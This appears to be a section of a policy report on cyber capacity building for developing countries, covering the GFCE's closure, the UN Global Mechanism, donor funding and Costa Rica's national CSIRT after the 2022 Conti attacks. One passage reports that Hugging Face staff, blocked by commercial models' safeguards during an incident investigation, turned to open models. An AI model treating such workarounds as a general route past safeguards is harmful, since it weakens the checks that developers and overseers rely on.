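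Even so, the design could work for friendly governments with weak security if they have a few people to act on the results. It would do little for governments that Washington distrusts, since neither side would want the visit. The Pacific islands fall between these two groups. The intruders there may not interest American hunters enough, but Australia's teams already have a reason to go, and some hosts may find it easier to let in a foreign ministry than a military command. If DFAT's experts had vetted access to a strong model, they could use it on a host ministry's systems the day they arrived, unless Washington had suspended foreign access again.

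## Brokers between donors and recipients: the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise and the United Nations

The United States sends hunt teams where it expects to learn something, and Australia sends its teams to the Pacific. A government that belongs to no alliance, and whose intruders don't interest the United States, has to find its own helpers. A donor may be willing to train its analysts but not know that the government wants the training. A capacity-building broker collects requests from governments that want lasting help, keeps track of who funds and runs projects, and puts the right people in touch.

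A broker handles projects that last for years and is open to states outside every alliance, whereas NATO's clearing house serves only allies and handles incidents already under way. The small country with the encrypted tax office would turn to a broker after recovering its files, when its government wanted four trained analysts and did not know who might pay for them.

For ten years, the best-known broker was the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise (GFCE), which began in the Netherlands. It has closed, and governments are trying to build some of its functions into a new permanent forum at the United Nations.

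### What the GFCE did

The GFCE started in 2015 with 42 members, according to a 2021 GFCE presentation. By January 2026 it had over 260 members and partners, including governments, international organisations, companies and academics.

Much of the work took place in working groups on national policy, incident response and critical infrastructure, cybercrime, and skills. A fifth group dealt first with technical standards and later with emerging technologies. GFCE (2020) reported that over 85 percent of the community took part. The groups brought together people who fund, run and receive projects, so that two donors would be less likely to pay for the same country's cyber strategy. The agenda in GFCE's *Annual Meeting 2024 Report* (2024) includes a session on what incident responders were not getting from capacity building and another on preparing for quantum computers that could break today's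 encryption.

Regional hubs did similar work closer to the recipients. In a review of the first decade, GFCE (2025) described a shift towards help that recipients had asked for. The hub directors had also seen this shift in their regions.

The forum also had a public database called Cybil. According to Cybil Portal's *About the GFCE*, members wanted one site for sharing information about projects, tools and publications. An official from the country with the encrypted tax office could use it to look up which donors had paid for training in neighbouring states and whom they had hired to provide it.

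The GFCE's conferences were meant to reach people who control larger budgets. The first, in Ghana in November 2023, produced the Accra Call, a voluntary framework that urges governments and development agencies to treat cyber resilience as part of ordinary development work. A practical reason is that development programmes bring more funding and wider political reach than security talks do, according to *Capacity-building* (Makumane and Martynova, 2026), a chapter published by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). The second conference, in Geneva on 13 and 14 May 2025, drew over 700 people, according to the Swiss foreign ministry (FDFA). Alongside it, the African Union's development agency and the World Economic Forum organised a high-level meeting on capacity building in the Global South, especially Africa.

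### How many requests it matched

One of the forum's core tasks was matching needs to offers. By 2020 it had a service for this called a "Clearing House Mechanism", which handled projects rather than emergencies. The forum does not appear to have published how many requests it received, how many found a donor or what the resulting projects achieved. The figures under "our impact in numbers" on its website covered members, participants and items uploaded to Cybil.

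The results of a broker's introductions are hard to count. If an African official met a European donor in a working group and a project followed two years later, the project would appear in the donor's accounts, and nobody could say whether it would have happened without the meeting. Formal requests are easy to count, though, and a broker that does not publish how many it has met gives its funders little reason to continue paying.

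The Global Forum on Cyber Expertise helped run the Women in International Security and Cyberspace Fellowship, which brings women to UN negotiations on cyber security. In July 2026 the fellowship had 37 fellows from 30 countries, and two of the three people in Kiribati's delegation were there because of it. This is a visible achievement in diplomacy, but it does not give ministries staff to read their system logs.

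The United States, a founding member, withdrew from the GFCE after a presidential memorandum of 7 January 2026, according to MeriTalk's *White House Cuts Ties With GFCE Cyber Group*. *America's Cyber Withdrawal Needs a Replacement* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, argued that the country was giving up contacts and shared expertise that would be hard to rebuild quickly. It added that bilateral agreements might fill some of the gaps, but without the same scale or continuity.

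The other members soon faced the same problem. In July, Switzerland told a UN meeting that the GFCE Foundation "has had to cease its operations", according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026). The Swiss delegate did not say when or why. The American departure may have contributed, but the delegate also spoke of learning from the forum's shortcomings, without listing them.

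In May 2026, Switzerland and DCAF, a Geneva centre that advises governments on running their security services, announced that they were working to set up a "community hub" that would carry on the forum's coordination work. The Swiss statement covers coordination and exchange between experts but does not say who will maintain Cybil or whether the hub will take requests from governments.

### The UN's principles and its permanent forum

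UN members came to capacity building through security diplomacy. They agreed on a framework for how states should behave in cyberspace, including 11 voluntary norms, but many governments pointed out that they could not follow it without trained people and working institutions. In 2021 a working group open to all member states adopted principles for capacity building. Under these principles, help should be sustainable, evidence-based, aimed at results, politically neutral, transparent and free of conditions, and it should respect the recipient's sovereignty.

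The principles left difficult terms undefined. Makumane and Martynova found that some delegations took "politically neutral" to mean that UN reports should not name particular organisations, and Russia, Cuba and Iran were among those that objected to references to bodies such as the GFCE. Other states saw naming a successful scheme as transparency. States also disagreed about "without conditions". Some understood it to rule out political conditions, while others also objected to making funding depend on a recipient's progress in carrying out the agreed norms. On that broader reading, a developer that vets an agency before letting it use a frontier model is imposing a condition.

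In 2026 a permanent body, the Global Mechanism, took over from the UN's temporary working groups. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* (2026) describes the mechanism's five-year cycle, in which a plenary and two thematic groups meet in each of the first four years and a review conference takes place in the fifth. One of these groups deals only with capacity building. Both groups are due to meet for the first time from 7 to 11 December 2026. The mechanism decides by consensus, so any state can block a decision.

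States can also keep outside experts away. In the first round, a single state could block an organisation from taking part without giving a reason, and states blocked 50 of the 92 that applied. This does more harm in capacity building than in most areas of diplomacy, because companies, universities and non-profit groups run many of the projects. Switzerland complained that the vetoes deprived the capacity-building group of the expertise it was meant to mobilise. EU Cyber Direct adds that many delegations have no regular way to take in outside expertise even when someone offers it.

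### A portal with a sponsor and a fund without money

The UN plans to set up a portal and a fund. India proposed the portal in 2022. It is to include a resource library, a training calendar, a discussion board and a catalogue that matches opportunities to needs. Supportive governments argued that officials in poorer states cannot search dozens of separate schemes, and that a UN site would be free of donors' politics. Several Western governments objected that it would duplicate platforms that already held thousands of documents and projects. That objection is weaker now that the organisation behind Cybil has closed.

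In July 2026 India announced that it would pay for the whole portal, including its maintenance, and that its national CERT would help with the technical work. Donors still have no duty to answer the requests that governments post there.

The fund is much further from being set up. Malawi and Ghana welcomed it in July as if it were already established, but in 2025 states had agreed only to continue discussing how to develop and run it. The African Group, Brazil and Iran regard it as essential for developing countries. The United States, the EU and Canada pointed to the risk of duplication and to the UN's budget crisis. Members owed the UN $760 million at the end of 2024.

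States also disagree about whether companies should be allowed to contribute to the fund. Nigeria, speaking for the African Group, favoured private money, while Russia and Nicaragua feared that companies would use it to influence recipients' policies. This matters for AI defences because frontier developers are private companies. If the fund cannot accept their money, it may not be able to accept free use of their models either.

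### What delegations asked for in July 2026

The mechanism's first plenary ran from 20 to 24 July. When one afternoon session on capacity building began, 49 speakers had asked to speak. Nearly everyone agreed that help should follow the recipient's priorities.

African delegations mostly wanted a practical way to get help that already exists. Côte d'Ivoire asked for a UN tool that would let states identify their needs and then connect them with partners, programmes and funding. It wanted priority for national response teams, critical infrastructure, exercises and training. Cameroon proposed short guides to putting the agreed framework into practice and a mechanism for matching needs with expertise. Botswana wanted the mechanism to work through regional organisations, which know their members' circumstances. The Democratic Republic of the Congo asked how any of this would happen while the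 UN was short of cash. Malawi's delegate suggested judging success by whether countries end up better prepared, regardless of how many workshops they have attended, a test that would suit every scheme in this field.

Latin American delegations made similar requests but paid more attention to how the new group should work. Brazil wanted the UN to collect information on all programmes in one place, building on the UN secretariat's existing survey. Ecuador asked for indicators and follow-up, so that states could tell whether a project had worked. Argentina argued that training people is not enough if a country's infrastructure and software remain insecure. Mexico wanted predictable funding and disliked the labels "donor" and "beneficiary" because, in its view, every state has something to teach.

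The Pacific states were the most precise about what help small governments can absorb. Nauru, with 12,000 people, asked for a portal "designed for the official with 10 minutes to spare". Its delegate said the country can draft laws and strategies but cannot staff them alone, because each official already has several jobs. Vanuatu wanted an honest global comparison of needs with existing help. Kiribati reported that its cyber security strategy and its new digital institutions had each taken years of work by very few people, and that its partners had helped by being patient.

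Larger powers made proposals that reflected their own political interests. Russia proposed, and offered to fund, UN exercises in which national teams would respond to simulated attacks. China offered developing countries 5,000 AI fellowships over five years and opposed aid that requires recipients to exclude products from particular countries. Iran wanted the UN to run programmes itself as well as introduce donors to recipients, and asked the group to address sanctions that limit access to technology.

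Delegations usually mentioned AI in a list of new technologies. Vanuatu wanted the skills to assess AI services before adopting them, and the Bahamas wanted AI included in training for small island states. None of these delegations asked for a frontier model. These priorities make sense for a government with only two or three cyber security staff, but they may have to change as the time between a patch and an attack shrinks.

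### The roundtable on AI and INTAiC

On the plenary's first day, the Paris Peace Forum, a French non-profit that brings governments and companies together, held a side event with the French foreign ministry. The moderator said that most states felt left out of a debate that had centred on the most advanced powers and on relations between Europe and the United States. He asked how to share the benefits of AI in cyber security fairly, according to the United Nations' *Navigating the Challenges of AI in Cyberspace* (2026), which is also an automatic transcript.

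France's ambassador for digital affairs and AI said that a country with access to an AI system it does not control takes a huge risk, because someone else can switch the system off from one hour to the next. She did not name a case, but a month earlier Washington had forced Anthropic to disable its newest models, as Aldane reported in *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models*. She called for a "third way" in which states build their sovereignty through international cooperation, and she wanted companies to help write the standards, but she did not explain who would own the models.

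UNIDIR's head of security and technology thought it unrealistic to expect every country to develop its own AI. He expected most to rely on cloud services and shared infrastructure, the dependence the French ambassador warned against. He saw the task as protecting those shared systems and bringing more states into the group that can use AI for defence. He also warned that governments in a hurry to adopt AI tend to leave its security until last, and that they will need people who can respond to attacks on the AI systems themselves.

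Singapore's director for international cyber policy said his colleagues are beginning to use AI to rank vulnerabilities, sort malicious software and investigate incidents, but still have to establish when they can trust it. After the announcement of Claude Mythos, his agency wrote to company boards that preparing was their responsibility, not an IT employee's. He suggested asking what each of the UN norms that states agreed in 2015 requires when AI is a tool, a target or a threat. Southeast Asian states had already listed the capacities they need to carry out each norm. Adding AI to that list would give a broker specific needs to match with donors, such as a national team's need for training in AI-assisted log analysis.

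Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, proposed the most direct way to avoid dependence. Its head of machine learning and society argued that the core cyber capabilities will remain widely available, and described an attack that the company had disclosed four days earlier. Safeguards on commercial models prevented staff from using them to investigate, so they traced the attackers' routes with open models and kept all passwords and access keys inside the company. This is good evidence that open models can help with incident response, although he acknowledged that few organisations have as many model experts as Hugging Face.

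He was less convincing when he played down the importance of powerful models. He said that others had reproduced most of Anthropic's published findings with models small enough for a phone, and he was open about his company's interest in the argument. But finding a flaw in code is a narrower task than taking over a network, and on AISI's hardest range two newer models succeeded where an older one failed.

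The moderator also presented INTAiC, a network that the Paris Peace Forum had launched earlier that month. It brings together policy and technical experts from cyber security and AI security to produce reliable evidence about AI in cyber operations. Most of the evidence now comes from the companies that sell the models. The Paris Peace Forum is working with France's AI safety institute on what stops public agencies, universities and civil society groups from investigating for themselves. A state outside the AI frontier could use INTAiC's evidence to judge a supplier's claims or to decide which defences to buy first. INTAiC's stated aims do not include supplying tools.

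### A broker for one country

Ukraine has its own broker, the Tallinn Mechanism, a group of donor countries that coordinate civilian cyber aid to Ukraine. Italy's delegate dated it to 2023. Ukraine told the July plenary that the mechanism had helped keep essential public services running, and recommended it as a model. According to a Ukrainian government newspaper, its funds for 2026 total more than €32.4 million, nearly as much as the EU Cybersecurity Reserve has for three years. The UN's voluntary fund has no money.

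The difference in funding comes mainly from politics. The donors want Ukraine to withstand Russia, and had reason to help before a mechanism existed. Ukraine can also tell them exactly what it needs, because attackers constantly test its networks. A broker for Ukraine only has to sort out who pays for what, whereas the GFCE had to persuade donors to care about countries they rarely thought about, and its successors will have to do the same.

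Still, a group of neighbours could copy part of the arrangement by presenting donors with one agreed list of needs. The Pacific Islands Forum, the Pacific's main political body, has submitted a joint paper on its priorities. In May 2025 Germany and its partners in the Western Balkans set up a network in which the region's foreign ministries jointly choose priorities and the projects to address them. Singapore proposed a similar approach for the UN, in which regions would collect needs and the UN would make them visible to possible partners. A regional list would be shorter and better informed than a global catalogue, and ignoring it would be more embarrassing for a donor.

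### More meetings, or wider reach

Sceptics can fairly object that brokers add meetings to a field that already has too many and have no resources of their own that a victim can use. EUISS's *The future of cyber capacity building*, a paper for a UN side event in May 2024, proposed ways to manage the field's fragmentation. That month the UN held its first global roundtable on capacity building. Representatives of over 50 states attended, but there was little time to match needs with offers.

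Such meetings burden small states most. Kiribati's delegate asked the UN to rotate meeting times because a morning session in New York begins at five in the morning in Kiribati. The officials who would have to follow it online are the country's entire cyber security staff, so nobody is looking after the networks while they listen, and they still have to be at their desks the same day.

Supporters can reply that no other design reaches as many countries. All 193 UN members may speak in the Global Mechanism. The Marshall Islands, which never spoke in the earlier working group, did so for the first time in July. By comparison, NATO's clearing house serves 32 allies, the EU's travelling team is known to have worked on the networks of only three governments, and American hunters have visited just over 30 countries. FIRST, the professional association of incident response teams, had members in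 only 113 countries in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*.

The supporters are right about reach, but so far the UN has mostly given these states a chance to describe their needs. The portal will change that only if donors read it and reply. The UN could encourage them by publishing each year how many requests governments had posted, how many had received an offer and how long they had waited. The portal will hold both needs and opportunities, so the count would take little work, and it would provide the figure that the GFCE never published.

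A broker can help even if it owns no tools. An AI developer or a donor agency may be willing to help a ministry in Malawi but have no contact there and no way to judge what the ministry could use. A portal could list which companies and governments offer AI defences, who may apply, and which experts can help a national team run an open-weight model. It could also record whether an applicant has the staff to act on a list of security flaws. The developer would still decide whom to approve, and its home government could overrule it.

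## Building a national incident response team with donor money

Once a broker has found the small country a donor, somebody still has to build a standing national team, with analysts, legal powers, tools and a budget that the country keeps between attacks. Visiting teams and prepaid contractors work for a set number of days, whereas a national CSIRT is on duty when a sensor at the tax office raises an alarm on a Sunday. Any foreign specialists who come will also depend on it for access, logs and repairs.

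### From an assessment to a working team

Donors often start by assessing a country's existing cybersecurity capacity. One tool for this is the Cybersecurity Capacity Maturity Model (CMM), which the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre (GCSCC) at the University of Oxford published in late 2014. According to Cybil Portal's *CMM Cyprus Reassessment*, governments and their partners have used it more than 130 times in 90 countries.

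The model divides national capacity into five dimensions: policy and strategy, the public's attitudes to security, education and skills, law, and technical standards. Incident response falls under policy and strategy. Each dimension has several parts, which GCSCC's *The CMM* grades on five stages: start-up, formative, established, strategic and dynamic. A country reaches a stage only if it can show evidence for every indicator in that stage, so one missing indicator can hold it back. GCSCC counts almost 800 indicators in all, most of them yes-or-no questions.

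In a typical review, two to four reviewers spend three or four days in the country, according to Creese, Dutton and colleagues in *Cybersecurity Capacity Building*. They hold about ten two-hour discussions with officials, police, companies, academics and the existing response team. The government then goes through every score with the reviewers until both sides agree, which can add as much as a year, and it owns the final report. This makes the result easier to use at home, but the review is not an audit. A government has a reason to understate its capacity if it wants a grant, or to overstate it if it wants to attract investors.

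After the assessment, the team needs a legal mandate. Without one, the analysts can only advise, and ministers can ignore their findings. Costa Rica provided a mandate through Executive Decree 45061, which created a Cybersecurity Directorate in the science ministry and imposed duties on government institutions. The decree put the directorate in charge of the national CSIRT and a security operations centre, which monitors networks continuously.

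Staffing is harder to settle by decree. Keeping one analyst on watch around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or about five people after allowing for leave and illness. Adding a second analyst to each shift, to telephone the ministry while the first keeps watching, raises the number to ten. The four analysts in the small country's two-year project could therefore run a good daytime service but could not cover nights, when ransomware gangs also attack.

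The analysts also need sensors on the ministries' networks, a place to store logs, and machines for examining copied disks. A donor can buy all of this in one year, but most of the software comes with a licence that somebody must renew.

Joining FIRST, the association of incident response teams, costs little by comparison. Applicants need sponsors among existing members, so a new team has to show its work to an established one. Once it has joined, it knows whom to call when stolen taxpayer records turn up on a server in another country. Roughly 80 states still had no member team in 2025.

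The last step is to fund salaries and licences from the national budget once the donor has gone. It makes sense for the project's planners to agree on this with the finance ministry before they buy anything, because the ministry has the most reason to negotiate while the donor's money is still on offer.

### Who pays

Barmpaliou and Pawlak (2025), in *Between Ambition and Pragmatism*, mapped the funders as the United States was beginning to cut its foreign aid. Most donor governments give grants and technical assistance, which pay for advisers, courses, study trips and a CSIRT's first equipment. The table shows some of the main channels they list.

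| Funder | Channel | Started | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | International part of the National Cyber Security Programme, later joined by other funds | 2012 | Worldwide |
| European Union | Cyber funding within its foreign aid, including a training centre in the Dominican Republic from 2022 | 2013 | Worldwide |
| United States | State Department's Cybersecurity Capacity Building Program | 2014 | Worldwide |
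| South Korea | Global Cybersecurity Center for Development | 2015 | Developing countries |
| Australia | Cyber and Critical Tech Cooperation Program | 2016 | Indo-Pacific |
| Singapore | ASEAN Cyber Capacity Programme, with its own training centre from 2019 | 2016 | Southeast Asia |
| Japan | Training centre in Bangkok, run with Thailand | 2018 | Southeast Asia |
| World Bank | Cybersecurity Multi-Donor Trust Fund | 2021 | Low- and middle-income countries |
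| France | Cyber school in Dakar, with Senegal | 2021 | Mostly West and Central Africa |

These are hard to total because one government may pay through its foreign ministry, development agency, police and armed forces. Those offices also want different things. Barmpaliou and Pawlak point out that a recipient should find out which part of the donor government is paying, since that usually determines the project's aims.

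The World Bank's fund gets its money from Estonia, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. It is one of a group of grant schemes that prepare countries to use larger loans for cyber security, or to build security into other digital projects. The Inter-American Development Bank approved its first loan purely for cyber security in 2018, to Uruguay.

Regional networks do more to connect existing teams than to fund new ones. The Organization of American States (OAS) has CSIRTAmericas for teams in its region, and AfricaCERT links teams in Africa. The OAS has also raised corporate money, including from Cisco and the Citi Foundation for an innovation fund.

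Newer donors are harder to assess. Qatar paid for a United Nations centre against cybercrime, which opened in Doha in 2023. In October 2025 Saudi Arabia launched a Global Initiative for Capacity Building in Cyberspace with several UN agencies, according to a press release on the business news site Zawya (2025) that gives no funding figures. China's AI fellowships go to individuals, and it will take years to see how many recipients defend a government's networks.

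The United States had built one of the widest ranges of programmes. The State Department began training foreign police and prosecutors to fight cybercrime in 2004. In 2018 it and the development agency USAID began leading a partnership with ten other departments and agencies. In December 2023 Congress created a separate fund that could pay for long-term capacity and rapid help after an attack. In 2025 the Trump administration closed most of USAID's programmes and moved the rest to the State Department. These cuts also halted the project in Moldova.

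Some projects survived. *Rubio pledges US support for Costa Rica's fight against cyberattacks, drug trafficking* (Ching, 2025) reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio, visiting San José in February 2025, promised Costa Rica continued help with its cyber defences. One likely reason is that the State Department, not USAID, already handled most American aid to Costa Rica, much of it for policing and security. A recipient has little control over a donor's budget, but it can ask how the budget is organised and avoid relying on a single donor for its whole team.

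### Costa Rica after the attacks of 2022

In April 2022 a criminal group called Conti broke into Costa Rica's Finance Ministry and demanded $10 million not to publish the data it had stolen. In late May attackers used stolen login details to break into the Social Security Fund, which provides public health care. Lawfare, an American site on law and national security, reported that the attacks disrupted both institutions' digital services for more than two months. President Rodrigo Chaves declared a state of emergency. The Fund had recovered all the systems it considered essential by October, more than four months after the attack, according to The Tico Times' *Costa Rican Social Security Fund Fully Recovers After Cyber-Attack* (2022).

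The science ministry, MICITT, then surveyed 226 other government institutions to see how well they could have coped. Q Costa Rica's *Most institutions in Costa Rica do not have cybersecurity personnel* reported that 188 of them, more than four in five, had no specialised cyber security staff, and so had nobody whose job was to act on a warning. The survey also found that 28 were using systems that outside suppliers had built without considering security. These gaps existed even though Costa Rica is far from the poorest country to suffer such an attack.

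The United States sent help soon after the attacks. In January 2023 another attack encrypted 12 servers at Costa Rica's transport ministry. In March the United States announced a further $25 million to set up a national security operations centre and protect government systems, according to the White House's *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on U.S. Cybersecurity Support* (2023). Chaves had asked for the money. Most of it was for the centre, which would sit inside MICITT, and the rest was for training, hardware, software licences and planning advice, according to Axios' *U.S. grants Costa Rica $25M to bolster cybersecurity efforts* (2023). Congress still had to approve the plan.

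The operations centre was also in Costa Rica's own plans. Digital Watch's *Costa Rica's national cybersecurity strategy 2023-2027* lists it alongside a stronger leading role for MICITT and clearer responsibilities across government. So the donor paid for something the country had chosen, which donors do not always do.

According to the *Memoria 2025-2026*, MICITT's annual report, the Cybersecurity Directorate became a permanent body with 21 staff in 2025, which helped the government lift the state of emergency. Ministries and providers of essential services also received security software and technical support through the American project. MICITT says the directorate detected and contained attacks faster than before, but gives no times. More than two years after the announcement, part of the American money still had to be paid out before the project could finish, and officials had been reviewing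 that part.

If each of the team's 21 members cost $50,000 a year, which is only an assumption, the team would cost about $1 million a year, and the $25 million grant would pay for it for more than two decades. The comparison is a little unfair because the grant also protects ministries across the government. Still, it shows that staff cost little compared with equipment, and that a country that has accepted the equipment can usually afford the staff if it decides to.

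Two public scores of Costa Rica's progress differ but could both be right. MICITT's report cites a 2025 study by the Inter-American Development Bank and the OAS that ranked the country among the five most mature in Latin America and the Caribbean, a comparison with neighbours that have the same problems. The National Cyber Security Index's *Costa Rica* (2026), updated in August from information that officials supplied, gives it 61.67 out of 100 and ranks it 71st in the world. Neither score counts successful attacks. Rubio mentioned 110 million cyberattacks a year against Costa Rica, but totals that large usually include failed automated probes, so they are weak evidence of whether the country is safer.

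The best evidence of success is that three years later the team still exists, has a decree behind it and works outside emergency rules, which is more than many projects leave. It is still unclear whether another attack like Conti's would do less damage. The directorate has 21 people for more than 200 institutions, or about one for every 11. Unless the institutions have hired their own staff since the survey, faster warnings from the centre will often reach people who do not know how to act on them.

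### Whether capacity reduces harm

Donors assume that a country with more cyber capacity suffers less from attacks. Creese and colleagues tested this with the Oxford model in a 2020 study, published in the *Journal of Cyber Policy* in 2021. They combined reviewers' assessments of 42 countries from 2015 to 2020 with OAS questionnaire results for 31 countries in Latin America and the Caribbean. They then averaged each country's scores on the model's five dimensions to place it on a scale from 1 (start-up) to 5 (dynamic).

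The average score was only 1.67, between start-up and formative, and 58 of the 73 countries scored below 2. Richer countries and countries with more internet users scored higher, and these two factors together explained 68 percent of the differences in scores. The study overstates how much income matters because it wrongly presents its figures as the effect of a 1 percent rise in income. The calculation uses logarithms, so a country with twice the income per person would score only about 0.15 higher.

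The researchers then tested whether countries with higher scores had better outcomes than others of similar wealth and internet use. The table shows the estimated difference for one full stage of capacity. One stage is a large step, about twice the typical spread between countries in the sample.

| Outcome | Countries | Difference for one stage more capacity | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
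| Share of software that is unlicensed | 40 | 18 percentage points lower | Yes |
| Share of computers that encounter malware | 41 | 5 percentage points lower | No |
| Individuals' use of digital technology (scale of 1 to 7) | 58 | 0.61 higher | Yes |
| Businesses' use of digital technology (same scale) | 58 | 0.60 higher | Yes |
| Government's use of digital technology (same scale) | 58 | 0.69 higher | Yes |
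| Citizens' political voice and freedoms (scale of about -2.5 to 2.5) | 73 | 0.56 higher | Yes |

These results support the researchers' claim that capacity goes together with good outcomes, but they are much weaker evidence that it stops attacks. Malware encounters are the only outcome in the table that measures hostile activity directly, and the true difference there could be anywhere from about 15 points lower to 4 points higher. The measure also covers only computers that run Microsoft's security software and send data to the company, so it misses most machines with pirated systems. Lower piracy helps security indirectly, because unlicensed software often gets no updates.

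It is also unclear whether cyber capacity increases digital use or the reverse. Governments that use digital services heavily have more to protect, and may build capacity for that reason. The figures for digital use end in 2016, but some capacity reviews date from as late as 2020, so in those countries digital use was measured before the capacity that supposedly increased it. A stronger test would review the same countries twice and compare the changes. This is possible, since Cyprus was reviewed in 2017 and has since had a second review.

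The study has two further limits for a donor choosing what to fund. The five dimensions are so closely correlated that the study can't separate the effect of a CSIRT from that of a good law or a well-educated public. It also doesn't distinguish who paid for the capacity it measures, so it can't show whether a grant creates as much capacity as a country's own slow investment.

Later claims are no better supported. At the Saudi forum in October 2025, Stéphane Straub, the World Bank's chief economist for infrastructure, said that a country moving from the bottom quarter to the top quarter in cyber preparedness could raise its income per person by 1.5 percent. The figure is modest enough to be plausible, but it has the same problem, because rich countries find it easier to prepare. Donors are also still working out how to measure results. At the GFCE's Geneva conference in May 2025, the Inter-American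 Development Bank held a session, moderated by the GCSCC, on how to measure results and hold projects to account (GCSCC, 2025).

Without better studies, a funder can still collect useful numbers from its own project. These include how long the team took to detect an intrusion before and after the project, how many of the flaws it reported were fixed by ministries within a month, and how many of the trained analysts still work there after three years. A CSIRT can get all of these from its own records, and an outside evaluator can check them.

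### Staff who leave

The most common worry about capacity building is that trained people leave, and the worry grows as the training improves. GFCE's *Global Cyber Expertise Magazine* (2024) reports that women in Africa who received training and mentoring in cyber security raised their incomes by between 200 and 450 percent. This is very good for the women, but a ministry with fixed salary grades can find that it can no longer afford the analysts it has trained. The same issue notes that many African organisations expect to hire fully trained specialists and neglect to develop their own, so a ministry that trains people is in effect training them for other employers.

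The country keeps some of the skills that its CSIRT loses. An analyst who moves to a bank still defends that bank, and knows whom to call when it is attacked. The country loses analysts' skills entirely only when they emigrate. But the tax office gets no benefit from a well-defended bank, and a CSIRT of four that loses two people may stop functioning.

Permanent regional training centres are one practical way to deal with staff turnover. When someone resigns, the replacement can join the centre's next class, which isn't possible with a one-off course in the capital. Japan's centre in Bangkok, France's in Dakar and the EU's in the Dominican Republic all work this way, and a small country can use them without employing its own instructors. Costa Rica is trying to build its own version. It has asked a South Korean fund at the Central American Bank for Economic Integration for money to copy Korea's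 K-Shield training scheme, which would give it a regular supply of specialists. As of MICITT's latest report, the bank and Korea were still considering the request.

A school can train replacements for staff who leave, but to keep staff the government has to pay more or offer something a bank cannot, such as unusual cases and a public role. It can also ask for a fixed period of service in return for training. Donors could contribute to salaries for several years on a falling scale, so that the finance ministry takes over gradually. Many donors avoid paying salaries because they fear the commitment will never end, but training people who leave within a year is also expensive.

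### Licences that lapse

Software raises a similar difficulty because its licences expire. Part of Costa Rica's American grant was for licences, and those for security tools usually last a year or a few years. After that, detection systems stop receiving updates or stop working altogether unless the government pays to renew the licences from its ordinary budget.

That budget has many other claims on it. Luis Adrián Salazar, a former technology minister of Costa Rica, told a panel in June 2025 that developing countries think about reducing poverty and improving access to water before they think about artificial intelligence. According to Digital Watch's *Open Forum #3 Cyberdefense and AI in Developing Economies* (2025), another speaker, Ram Mohan of the internet company Identity Digital, added that preparation attracts less money than a crisis does. Costa Rica's history fits this, since the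 large grant came after the attack, and there is no crisis to justify a renewal three years later.

Longer funding helps more here than it does with staff. Multi-year loans from a development bank, like Uruguay's, finance the government's own plan, and the finance ministry that has to repay the loan has a reason to keep the result working. But a poor country must then borrow for something that earns no revenue. Barmpaliou and Pawlak suggest that donors instead put cyber security into every digital project they fund. If a donor is paying for a new online tax system, a few percent of the cost could cover its monitoring for as long as the system runs. The money would also reach the tax office directly, which a grant to the national CSIRT may never do.

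### Projects that follow the donor's wishes

A donor can also build something well that doesn't fit the recipient's plans. In August 2023, five months after the White House's announcement, U.S. Southern Command's *Partnership with Costa Rica to Establish Cyber Security* (2023) described a second American project, worth $9.8 million over three years, to give the Ministry of Public Security its own cyber security operations centre by 2026. Costa Rica has no army, so that ministry does some of the work of a defence ministry and may well need separate monitoring. But the national strategy aimed to concentrate leadership in MICITT, and two centres provided by different parts of the American government fit that aim only if they share what they detect.

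The forensic work had a milder version of the same problem. The EU is paying for a cyber intelligence laboratory and a forensics laboratory for MICITT, the judicial police and the intelligence directorate. A first specialised course took place in June 2025, and in September South Korean trainers taught digital forensics to about 25 officials from the same three bodies. The first package of EU equipment arrived only in March 2026, according to *Costa Rica strengthens its cybersecurity with support from the European Union* (2026) from FIAP, the Spanish agency leading the project. The first trainees therefore waited nine months to use their skills on the laboratory's own machines.

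These projects are reasonable, since investigators need forensic skills and repeated training may help them. But donors find it easier to equip three capable agencies in the capital than to put a competent administrator in each of 188 institutions, which is slow work and gives them no laboratory to open. The survey suggested that the lack of administrators was the larger gap.

Donors also bring political aims. Rubio's promise of cyber help in San José came with support for Costa Rica's 5G mobile network, from which Washington had been pressing to exclude the Chinese supplier Huawei. There is no sign that the cyber grant depended on excluding Huawei. A government in that position would still hesitate to buy Chinese equipment or ask China to train its analysts, so a country that wants freedom of choice has a reason to take help from several donors. Its few officials must then write reports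 for each of them.

A government's cheapest protection is to write a list of its needs before it talks to any donor. Costa Rica's strategy served as such a list fairly well for the national centre. An assessment with the Oxford model can also serve, provided the government uses the result to refuse offers as well as to attract them.

### A donor project with AI tools

The projects in Costa Rica supply security software, forensic equipment and courses. Public descriptions of these projects and of the new Saudi initiative mention no frontier model. Poland and Ukraine got access to OpenAI's tools from the company itself. The closest thing to donor-backed AI help for CSIRTs in general is the AI Cybersecurity Readiness Metric for Nations, which the GCSCC presented in Geneva in 2025. It is meant to show governments where AI leaves gaps in their defences.

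Specialists disagree about whether AI should come next. On the June 2025 panel, Mohan argued that AI had made most national cyber strategies obsolete, and that a developing country could overtake richer ones because the work depends mainly on knowledge and skills. Christopher Painter, a former American cyber diplomat who once led the GFCE, worried that talk of AI would distract from basics that many countries still lack, such as a national CERT and trained police. He favoured updating the existing strategies because they had taken years to write. Philipp Grabensee, a lawyer, urged developing countries to trade something quickly for access to American or Chinese models.

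Events since then have strengthened Mohan's case about urgency more than the one about overtaking. A strategy that allows a month for patching is now out of date. But institutions still need Painter's basics to repair the flaws a model finds. If MICITT received a list of 500 flaws, most would be in institutions that had no security staff at the ministry's last published count.

A donor could start with the 28 institutions whose suppliers built their systems without regard for security. When Microsoft or the Linux project fixes a flaw, everyone gets the patch. Nobody does this for a permit system that a local firm wrote for one ministry ten years ago, so using an AI model to review its code would do work that no one else is likely to do. The project would need a test copy of the system, a programmer to check each repair before it goes live, and the source code, which the ministry may not own.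 It could measure its results by the number of flaws fixed.

Running the model would probably be the smaller part of the budget. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run in AISI's test cost $168. Reviewing old code is a different task from attacking a network, but even a hundred runs at ten times that cost would come to $168,000, less than 1 percent of the American grant. The programmers would cost more, and they would have to stay. Unlike a licence that a donor buys once, usage fees rise with every search, and a CSIRT that cannot predict the bill may stop searching before the year ends. A donor that wants the tool in use after the project ends would have to prepay several years of usage or agree on a yearly ceiling, and work as hard to secure the salary of the person who reads the results.

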